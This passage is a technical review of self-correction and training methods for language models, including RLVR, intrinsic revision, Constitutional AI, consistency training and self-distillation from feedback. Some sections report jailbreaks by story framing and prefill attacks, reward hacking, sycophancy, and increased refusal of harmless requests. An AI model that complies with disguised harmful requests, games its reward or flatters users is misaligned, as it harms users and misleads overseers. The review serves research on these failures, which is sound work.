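Lost diversity is a better explanation for those cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that RLVR helps when a model's most common answer is correct and hurts when the model produces the correct answer less often than another answer. A model can therefore learn something new on some problems while losing rare successes on others, and a total across problems would show only the net loss.

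Yue and colleagues tried to restore the lost variety by raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its token choices were as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's token choices were already more random than its base model's, but its final answers were much less varied. Matching randomness token by token may therefore not restore the variety of solutions.

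Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models did clearly better after training with up to 64 attempts per question, but that the gap narrowed towards 256. The paper concludes that training mainly makes facts the model already stores easier to retrieve. Easier retrieval can still matter a great deal, because users and self-correction pipelines usually make only a few attempts at each problem.

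The choice of training problems may matter most for pipelines. Developers often select problems that the model can already solve some of the time, because GRPO gets no training signal from groups of attempts that all fail. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that the problems in DeepMath-103K were chosen to be solvable, and that Llama-3.1-8B solves them within a few attempts. DAPO lost coverage on this dataset in Wu and colleagues' comparison, so the model had little need for new methods in that run.

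Training on harder problems can change the result. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes runs that each used problems from a single band of difficulty. Training on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on bands with more successes could lower it. Ordinary training in the same paper also made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but as training continued, those gains were offset by a growing number of problems the model could no longer solve.

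## Revisions made without outside feedback

The training runs and audits so far used a verifier but no critique step. Many pipelines instead use a critique step but no verifier. The model reviews and rewrites its own answer, with no test result, tool output or second opinion added to the prompt. This can't add information, according to the data-processing argument, but it might still bring out something the model already contains and failed to use on its first attempt.

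### Asking a model to check its own answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, named this setting intrinsic self-correction. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again with the review in the prompt. Two rounds lowered GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, one round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%, probably because being asked for a review led it to switch from the right option to another plausible one.

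Earlier papers had reported large gains from the same procedure. In some of those experiments, an answer key stopped the loop as soon as the model was right, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday questions. Each question has five options, so following each wrong answer with up to two random guesses among the options not yet ruled out would have raised the score to 87.9%.

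Another reported gain, on a constrained writing task, came from instructions that were in the revision prompt but missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revising lowered the score to 75.1%.

None of this shows how well a good reviser would do under the same conditions. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with paid annotators who had no special expertise, using the same tasks and prompts. The models and annotators answered once, then saw their answer again and chose whether to keep it. The three tasks were guessing a film reviewer's 1-to-10 rating from the text of the review, matching an answer to a mathematics question with the reasoning behind it, and reasoning about the order of events.

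| Reviser | Film ratings, squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics, accuracy | Order of events, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
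| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |

People improved on all three tasks, but none of the models did. Tao and colleagues then compared each model's revisions with fresh answers it gave without seeing its first one, and repeated the comparison ten times. On the mathematics task, four of the five models did about equally well either way and Claude did 2 percentage points worse when revising, so a revision was in effect another sample. On the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% with revisions and 53.0% with fresh answers. Tao and colleagues write that there was no significant gain, but their table of tests lists this one as significant.

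On film ratings, all five models did worse when they revised their answers. This was partly because the prompt asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. With a neutral prompt, they made far fewer changes and their performance fell less. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also lost a little accuracy on the mathematics task when they revised.

Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of outside information, but the annotators improved without any, so the models must also have failed to use the information they had. On the mathematics task, the models changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, so they could detect errors to some extent. Finding the right answer was harder. When the experimenters told the models which answers were wrong, Llama corrected 17% of them and DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing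 among the three remaining options.

If revising is just sampling again, the critique step helps a pipeline no more than extra first attempts would, and the pass rate *c* does not change.

### Errors a model can fix but leaves alone

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to fix it or may simply not apply it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply contains it, and the model continues from there. The measure is

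blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Across 14 models, the recovery rate was on average 64.5% lower for errors in the model's own reply than for identical errors in the user's message. With a drop of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap on average, so the models clearly had the knowledge they needed in these cases. Tsui attributes the failure to training data. The median example in common fine-tuning datasets contains no words like "Wait", while the median in one dataset written by reasoning models is 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

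Planted errors are an easier test, though, because many are slips the model would not have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may have had it but failed to use it even when the errors were presented as someone else's.

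### Training a model to revise

If prompting is unreliable, a developer can train the revision step. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) compares several ways of doing this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, including its own method, SCoRe. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
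|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Copying successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus cases where both attempts were right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Copying wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A simple pipeline would train the model to copy successful revisions, but this made the second attempt no better. Kumar and colleagues found two reasons. One is distribution shift, which arises because the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Correction data therefore has to come from the model's current mistakes.

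Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts meets that requirement but runs into the other problem, which they call behaviour collapse. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct errors or by giving its best first answer and leaving it unchanged, and in practice it learned to do the latter.

SCoRe works against this in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the base model, so there are still errors to correct. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, a right second attempt earns 3 after a wrong first attempt but only 1 after a right one, and a wrong second attempt after a right first one earns −2.

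SCoRe training turned an 11.2-point drop in accuracy between the first and second attempts into a 4.4-point gain. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Fixes increased more on programming problems, where the share corrected on the second attempt rose from 7.9% to 15.2%. The model revised without feedback, but its training rewards came from an answer key or a set of tests, so even SCoRe depends on outside information.

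Training can also teach the form of a correction without making corrections more successful. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added a fixed pattern to models' internal activity, which pushed their answers towards an unrelated topic. When asked how to calculate a probability, Llama-3.3-70B began to discuss body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. Smaller models rarely did this. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of such recoveries written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted its answer more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

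That seems to conflict with Tsui's result, where fine-tuning on corrections raised the number of right answers. A likely reason is that McKenzie and colleagues kept the disturbance on while the model tried to recover. When they gave an undisturbed Llama-3.3-70B the same off-topic openings, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under the disturbance. They tried only one training recipe and never trained a model while disturbing it. A fixed misconception may act more like the disturbance than like a planted error, because it is still present when the model revises.

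### Revisions guided by a written principle

Self-review works better when the fault is in the model's behaviour and the developer can describe the desired behaviour in a sentence. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then asked it to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When they asked it to remove the harmful content, it rewrote the reply to advise against hacking and mention the legal risk.

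The researchers then paired this revision with the original request and fine-tuned a model on many such pairs. They used about 183,000 harmful prompts, with four revisions per prompt, and drew one of 16 written principles at random for each revision.

Training a model on its own revisions can teach it behaviour it doesn't show by default, because it was already able to write the better reply. Its pretraining text contains plenty of objections to breaking into other people's networks, but helpfulness training had made them unlikely as a first response. Suppose the model declines once in 10,000 attempts when given the request alone, but 80% of its revisions decline when the principle is in the prompt. The coverage coefficient falls from 10,000 to 1.25, so the first round already produces plenty of good examples. Bai and colleagues similarly explain that this stage changes the model's typical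 responses so that the reinforcement learning that follows needs less exploration.

The critiques seem to have mattered less than the principles. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but its revisions were usually less harmful than its original replies. Skipping the critique made little difference for large models, though small models did worse without it. Besides the principles, people supplied a few example critiques and revisions in the prompts to keep the model from confusing the two steps.

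Constitutional AI fixes its principles before training, but in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to apply whatever principles the prompt contains. Each model writes a draft, criticises it against the principles and revises it. GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions for the first phase of training. In the second phase, GRPO rewarded revisions that a judge preferred to the draft, as long as the drafts themselves did not get worse.

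On principles absent from training, an outside judge preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with untrained models that had the same principles in their prompts. The figure was 66.8% to 86.9% against untrained models that also went through a prompted critique and revision. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those from prompted revision, but their advantage held when Bell and colleagues counted only the cases in which the trained model's answer was shorter.

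### A principle cannot supply a missing fact

The coding model also illustrates a limit of this approach. Suppose it now has to use a company's in-house database library that appeared after its training ended. The library marks the place for a customer's name with a notation that no other library uses. The model's first attempt pastes the name into the command, as before. The prompt then adds the principle "never put user input into a command."

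The model recognises the fault and writes a parameterised query, so the principle has improved its behaviour. But the model marks the place for the name with a question mark, the notation many other libraries use, and the in-house library rejects the query. In further revisions, the model tries other familiar notations. If the right one turns up once in a billion revisions, the coefficient is still a billion, no matter how clearly the principle describes a safe query.

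A principle about honesty could still help here by leading the model to write that it does not know the library's notation, which is true and something the model is able to say. The pipeline could then train the model to admit ignorance in such cases, but it could not train the model to write the working function unless something outside the model supplied the notation.

### Borrowing the answer to a cleaner prompt

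Sometimes a model produces the missing behaviour once a distracting part of the prompt is removed. Models often agree with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) but answer the same question correctly when the user gives no opinion. Similarly, a model may refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions but comply when the request is part of a story, a common kind of jailbreak.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a model's good answers to correct its bad ones. The model answers a clean prompt and is then fine-tuned to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading addition. This method uses no critique, but as when a principle is added to the prompt, changing the prompt produces the training example. A second method trains the model so that its internal activity on the altered prompt matches its activity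 on the clean one.

In an early test, the researchers copied the internal activity from the clean prompt directly into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, which then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. This showed that much of the right behaviour was already present in the model. Training on clean answers cut the share of successful jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set, but the model also refused more harmless requests that look harmful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies similar methods to other threats, including prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

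Irpan and colleagues state that the method does not teach a model new good behaviour. For the jailbreak training, they kept only requests that the model refused when they were written plainly but answered when they were disguised. Without this filter, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests what happens when the clean answers are bad too. It uses open models fine-tuned to have known faults. Some learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Training on clean answers then raised the rate of sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average, and matching internal activity raised it by almost 19. The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, by about 50 points. The paper suggests that reward hacking takes many forms and is easily disrupted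 by changes to the prompt, while these models' sycophancy was much the same across prompts.

### When the judge shares the model's errors

A pipeline without outside feedback also needs some way to choose which revisions to keep, and often the same model does the choosing. Let *c* be the share of revisions that are right, *a* the chance that the judge approves a right one, and *b* the chance that it approves a wrong one. The share of kept revisions that are right is then

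*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

Suppose 10% of the revisions are right and the judge approves 90% of those. If it also approves 5% of the wrong ones, 67% of the training examples will be right. If it shares the misconception behind most of the errors and approves 60% of the wrong ones, only 14% will be right. In the 5% case, if the judge's mistakes are random, keeping only the revisions it approves twice raises the share of right examples from 67% to 97%. A second vote does not help if the judge approves the same wrong answers every time.

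With the in-house library, *c* is practically zero, so almost every function the judge approves is wrong. A judge that has never seen the library will probably approve a tidy query with a question mark. Training on these queries then makes the model use the invented notation more often. Running the function once would expose the error.

A model that judges its own answers can also apply the wrong standards. *Reflect* (2026) presents a method for revising answers against a written constitution and compares it with an adapted version of an older self-review procedure. In the adapted procedure, the model's feedback sometimes followed values from its earlier training, such as general helpfulness, instead of the constitution in the prompt. Rewording the prompts and examples largely solved this. Bai and colleagues' second stage used a model's own comparisons as the reward for harmlessness. After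 too much training, replies to most harmful prompts included "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

Using a different model as the judge does not always help. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, copying the model's own answers left sycophancy almost unchanged, while copying its self-refined answers raised it by 7.8 points. Sycophancy also increased when a reward model, trained by another developer to score answers, chose among the candidates. It is unclear how this selection increases sycophancy, because in most of the paper's tests a candidate's score was only weakly related to whether it was misaligned.

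But a model can be a useful judge of work it could not reliably produce. Bell and colleagues repeated the second phase of their training with one 8-billion-parameter model, using its own base version as the judge. The trained model's answers won 89% of comparisons with the base model's, up from 78% after the first phase alone. Training with a stronger judge raised the figure to 95%. Claude Opus 4.8 judged these comparisons, so the gain did not come from the model approving its own work. Human annotators who checked a sample of the main results preferred the trained model's answers in 85% of cases, compared with 91% for Claude. All the tests involved following principles stated in the prompt, which requires far less outside knowledge than producing a fact the model has never seen.

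## Corrections written after feedback on a failure

In the case of the in-house database library, running the function once can show the model a notation it would almost never have guessed. If the library rejects the question mark with an error message that quotes the required notation, the model can copy that notation into its next function. The pipeline can then train the model to write the working function from the task alone.

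### From one in a million to one in twenty

Suppose the model writes a working function once in a million attempts when the prompt contains only the task, but 5% of its revisions work when the prompt also contains a failed attempt and the error message. The feedback makes a working function 50,000 times more likely and reduces the coverage coefficient from a million to 20. For a 95% chance of at least one working function, a developer would need about 3 million attempts without feedback but only 59 revisions with it. If the developer sampled in groups of eight, about a third of the groups would contain a working function with feedback, compared with one in 125,000 without it.

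The developer can measure how much of this gain comes from the model by replacing the error message with a bare statement that the attempt failed. Suppose one revision in 10,000 then works. The model has become 100 times more likely to write the fix after being told only that its first attempt failed, and it had to find the alternative itself. The content of the error message accounts for the remaining factor of 500.

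How much of a correction comes from the feedback and how much from the model depends on the fault. When the model pastes a customer's name into a database command, a report that hostile input wiped the table only points to the problem, and the fix, a parameterised query, comes from the model's pretraining. With the in-house library, the environment's message supplies the notation, and the model reads the message and puts the notation in the right place.

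### Learning from revisions that follow a critique

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of feedback matters in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Llama-3.1-8B attempted a problem, received a critique from the larger model Qwen3-235B, and tried again. The researchers then trained Llama to produce the good second attempts in response to the original problem, with no critique in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt without feedback.

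| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

"GRPO on both attempts" rewards the first and second attempts but does not teach the model to give the second answer first. On two of the three puzzles it did no better than ordinary GRPO, so seeing critiques during training was not enough there. On the binary matrix puzzle it reached 95%, so teaching the model to give the second answer first could add little. The method in the last column adds a loss for predicting the critic's text.

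Learning from revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but the small model was learning from critiques written by a much larger one. A model that criticises itself may gain far less.

Revisions come from a different distribution than first attempts, so the importance ratio from off-policy learning applies. To get the exact gradient of the first-attempt success rate, a learner has to multiply each revision's contribution by

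π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*, attempt, critique)

In the one-in-a-million example, this weight is 1/50,000 for a working function, which cancels the benefit of the feedback. The exact gradient is tiny because it is proportional to the success rate. Answers that the critique made less likely can also get very large weights, which makes training unstable. Song and colleagues left the weights out, which biases the gradient but worked better than using the weights in full or capping them.

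They also scored each revision against the average score of the first attempts. If eight first attempts fail and all eight revisions pass, every revision gets an advantage of 1. Comparing the revisions with each other, as GRPO would, gives them all 0. Scoring against the first attempts worked better than training the model to copy the correct revisions. But if all the revisions fail too, they get an advantage of 0, and the model learns only from the loss for predicting critiques.

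### Scoring a failed attempt token by token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a method that doesn't need a correct revision. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model writes an attempt and receives feedback. The same model then processes the attempt again with the feedback in its prompt, and computes how likely each next token has become. In this role it is called the self-teacher. The advantage of a token *v* is

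*A*(*v*) = log( π(*v* | *x*, feedback, text so far) / π(*v* | *x*, text so far) )

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose that adding the feedback to the prompt lowers the probability of the plus sign from 90% to 5% and raises that of a closing bracket from 8% to 93%. Their advantages are −2.9 and +2.5, so training discourages the plus sign and encourages the bracket at that position. The formula contains no reward, so it still provides a training signal when every attempt fails.

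This allows a model to learn a rare fix in stages. Suppose the one-in-a-million function differs from the usual one in three consecutive tokens, each with a probability of 1% without feedback and 37% with it. A method that copies successes has to wait for an attempt that contains all three. SDPO can raise the probability of the first token using any failed attempt that reaches that position. Once the model writes that token more often, more of its attempts reach the second position, where SDPO can raise the probability of the next token in the same way.

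SDPO individually compares only the 100 tokens that were most likely before the feedback and groups the rest together. If the in-house notation begins with a token outside those 100, training can raise that token's probability only in proportion to its current value.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest questions. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Fine-tuning on correct answers written with the feedback in the prompt reached 42.7%. Training used half of each question's tests and the final scores used all of them, so these figures measure progress on the training questions, not new ones. SDPO depends on how well a model uses what is in its prompt. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

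Much of SDPO's gain relied on the model's own correct attempts. If another attempt at the same question has passed, SDPO includes it in the self-teacher's prompt. Before training, error output alone raised accuracy to 32.5%, while a correct solution from the model's own attempts raised it to 42.4%. After up to 60 updates, models trained with error output alone reached 39.9%, while those trained with both error output and correct solutions reached 48.3%.

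When no attempt succeeds, the only feedback left is the error output. Hübotter and colleagues tested this case on nine very hard questions, which the base model solved in less than about 0.05% of attempts. Each run worked on one question and updated the model after every 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs. Repeated sampling from the base model would have found one 42% of the time, and a long conversation that kept past feedback in the prompt did so 36% of the time.

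On 78% of the hard questions in these tests, the starting model never succeeded even with one round of feedback in the prompt. SDPO must therefore have made progress on some of them through a series of partial corrections. But the tests included only questions that at least one of the three methods solved, so the success rates are higher than they would be for hard questions in general.

SDPO was the only method to solve one of the questions, after 321 attempts. That could have been luck. If sampling fails 2,750 times, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.11%, and at that rate 321 attempts would produce a solution about 30% of the time.

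### Turning errors into lessons

SDPO relies on successes, so it works less well when they are rare. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPO did much worse with one attempt per problem than with eight. With only one attempt, the self-teacher never saw another attempt that had passed. An error message shows that a program failed, but often not which decision caused the failure.

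In their method, RESD, the model first interprets a failure by writing a reflection on the likely cause and the correction. It also adds general lessons to a playbook, a list it uses for all problems. Later reflections mark each lesson as helpful, harmful or neutral, and RESD deletes lessons with at least as many harmful marks as helpful ones. The self-teacher's prompt then contains the error, the reflection, the playbook and any correct solution saved from an earlier attempt. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt.

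| Task | Before training | SDPO | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in an invented language | 0.38% | 0.95% | 35.80% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, easy | 0% | 1.00% | 4.25% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, medium | 1.00% | 2.00% | 7.25% |
| Labelling financial terms | 39.28% | 40.93% | 53.66% |

In one example, the model has to write a program that accepts any tape containing the symbols BRBR in a row. Its first program refers to a state that doesn't exist and fails every test. The next passes 84% of the tests but rejects tapes that start with an irrelevant symbol. The third passes 96% but can get stuck in a loop when the tape runs out. The fourth passes them all. Each failure added a rule to the prompt, but according to the paper's appendix, a saved solution from an earlier attempt also guided the final program.

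The model that improved from 0.38% to 35.80% also had some successes before training, 2 in 528 attempts. Training involved about 3,000 attempts, so about 11 would have succeeded even at the starting rate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the saved solutions, the average share of tests passed fell from 77% to 60%. Removing the reflections lowered it to 51%, compared with 25% before training. Reflections on failures therefore helped a great deal with partial success, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of fully solved problems for these variants.

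The easy bouncing-objects task is stronger evidence of learning after a run of failures. The base model failed all 400 test attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.75%. After training, 17 of 400 attempts succeeded, far more than a 0.75% rate could plausibly produce. Choosing the best checkpoint by its validation scores inflates the result, but probably not by enough to explain it. Still, training involved about 2,500 attempts, so a true rate of 0.1% would have produced two or three successes for the model to learn from.

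RESD improved faster than GRPO early in training, using one attempt per problem where GRPO used eight. On the easy simulation task, RESD got worse after about 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest using RESD until successes are common and then switching to GRPO.

### Forecasting the gain before training

Developers can measure how much feedback helps before they train on it. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) compared a model's accuracy on programming questions with and without extra context, and called the difference the gap. They tested six kinds of context, including general programming advice, test feedback, and feedback combined with a correct solution from another attempt. They then trained on each with an SDPO-style method for 50 updates. The final gain in accuracy without the extra context was close to a fixed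 multiple of the gap:

- Qwen3-8B: gain ≈ 1.49 × gap
- Olmo-3-7B: gain ≈ 0.66 × gap

If feedback raises accuracy by 5 percentage points before training, the predicted gain from training is about 7.5 points for Qwen and 3.3 for Olmo. The gain from training can exceed the initial gain from feedback because the self-teacher improves along with the model. The relationship also held across four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with a predicted training gain of 1.51 times the feedback gain.

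The evidence for a law is weak. All the runs used one benchmark, and the reported p-value for Olmo implies that its line was fitted to only three kinds of context. He et al. also report cross-validation, which predicts each point from the others, but its accuracy figures are identical to those of the ordinary fit, even though leaving points out should make the predictions at least slightly worse.

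Hübotter and colleagues' results also show that the gap can't be the whole explanation. Before training, the self-teacher's accuracy was 42.4% when it was given a correct solution alone and 42.5% when it was also given error output. After training, the models reached 42.6% and 48.3%, respectively.

The law predicts no gain when feedback doesn't raise the success rate. That is a reasonable warning for a whole benchmark, but SDPO made progress on some individual questions where one round of feedback had produced no successes. A small sample can also miss a small increase in the success rate.

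Nor does a positive gap guarantee improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a model towards a better self-teacher can lower its success rate. Suppose a coding model writes these three functions with the following probabilities:

| Function | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy but safe | 40% | 10% |
| Unsafe | 59.99% | 30% |
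| Parameterised query | 0.01% | 60% |

Feedback raises the share of safe functions from 40% to 70%. However, SDPO's basic loss weights each option by how often the model already writes it, so the parameterised query barely affects the first update. Feedback also makes the clumsy safe function a quarter as likely and the unsafe function half as likely. If we treat each function as a single choice, the first update therefore moves probability from the clumsy safe function to the unsafe one. This harm occurs because the model rarely writes the best answer, the parameterised query, without feedback.

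Self-teachers can also score tokens badly. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested self-teachers with a reference solution in their prompts. The token scores did not pinpoint the marked errors in failed attempts or reliably separate right attempts from wrong ones. Their method instead generates a critique first and adds it to the self-teacher's prompt. With the critique in its own prompt, the model could continue a wrong attempt and solve some mathematics problems it could not solve by sampling. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) examines another failure, in agents that look up information as they reason.

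### Training only on explanations

A model can also learn from feedback without training on any solution. In Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT), a method from Light and colleagues, a coding agent attempts a task and then writes four short explanations of what happened. Each explanation names an important decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson applies. Training teaches the model to write these explanations when given the task and the attempt. It does not directly train the actions in the attempt, and the prompts for later attempts do not include the explanations.

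Light and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-4B on 767 programming tasks that it sometimes solved. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro, which has 731.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, 40 updates | ROFT, 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.2% | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.9% | 25.3% | 29.0% |

The paper's abstract gives ROFT's score on SWE-bench Pro as 26.8%, but the main text gives 29.0%. The 29.0% figure is better supported because it matches an appendix's count of 212 tasks solved out of 731. On SWE-bench Verified, ROFT solved only six more tasks than GRPO, which could easily be chance. ROFT did improve faster, reaching 49.0% after 1.3 hours of training, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%.

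The explanations seem to affect how the model acts. When Light and colleagues asked for explanations of how to solve a task more directly, later attempts took 13% fewer turns, but the solve rate was 58.4% instead of 61.6%. Telling the model whether its attempt had passed did not change the score on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because the record of an attempt already includes the results of tests the agent ran itself.

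Light and colleagues also claim that ROFT can start from tasks the model never solves. They trained separate copies of the model on one task each, with 64 attempts per update. On three of the tasks, the first 64 attempts all failed. The last column of the table gives the probability of a start at least that poor if the model had learned nothing and its solve rate had been at the later level from the beginning.

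| Task | Successes in first 64 attempts | Later solve rate | Chance of such a start without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy | 0 | 1.75% after 40 updates | 32% |
| SymbiFlow | 0 | 3.29% after 40 updates | 12% |
| SymbiFlow, longer run | 0 | 4.49% after 60 updates | 5% |
| Django | 0 | 0.73% after 40 updates | 63% |
| Pylint | 2 | 15.86% after 100 updates | 0.1% |

The zero scores on SymPy and SymbiFlow do not prove that the model was initially unable to solve these tasks. A model that always solved the SymPy task 1.75% of the time would fail 64 times in a row in about one case in three. After 64 failures, the upper limit on the true success rate is 4.6%, which is higher than every later rate on the three tasks that started at zero. Django's rate peaked at 1.15% and then fell.

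The longer SymbiFlow run looks more like learning, since a constant success rate of 4.49% would produce 64 straight failures only 5% of the time. But the researchers looked for tasks that started with 64 failures, and among 20 tasks with a true success rate of 4.49%, about one would start that way by chance. The later rates are fairly precise because each pools more than 1,000 attempts. The starting rate is less certain because the paper reports no larger sample of the base model.

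A developer could settle the question by drawing 1,024 attempts from the base model, the same number used in 16 training updates. If all of them failed, the starting rate would almost certainly be below 0.3%, and a later rate of 1.75% would be a real improvement.

The Pylint run is convincing evidence that ROFT can improve performance on a single task, but the model had already solved that task twice in its first 64 attempts. Even a small improvement on the other tasks could be useful, because at a solve rate of 1.75%, about 13% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and training could continue with GRPO.

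If ROFT did raise the rates on the other tasks, the information could have come from the feedback rather than the model. ROFT's prompt for an explanation includes the verdict and up to 3,000 characters of test output, so every update can bring in new facts about the task. But ROFT doesn't check whether the explanation is right. If the in-house library reported only a syntax error, the model might blame a missing semicolon, and training would teach it to repeat that mistaken explanation.

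## Partial credit and easier tasks in place of demonstrations

Feedback adds new information to the model's prompt. A developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and either give partial credit for solutions that fall short or have the model practise on tasks it can sometimes solve. The model still writes every solution in both cases.

### Ten tests instead of one verdict

Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, each test checks a separate feature, and the model gets each feature right 20% of the time. The model then writes a program that passes all ten about once in 10 million attempts. With a pass/fail reward, about one in 1.2 million GRPO groups of eight attempts contains a success.

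Now suppose the reward is the share of tests passed. A typical attempt passes two tests, but some pass none and others pass four. The chance that all eight attempts in a group get the same score is only about one in 10,000. Nearly every group therefore contains better and worse attempts, and GRPO makes the features of the better ones more likely. Complete successes become more common as a result:

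| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all ten | Groups of eight with a complete success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 0.8% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 80% | 11% | 60% |

Training can move down this table in small steps, each already likely given the model's current attempts. By the third row, complete successes are common enough to switch to pass/fail training. Token-level coverage gives a similar saving in theory, but here the tests only have to score finished programs.

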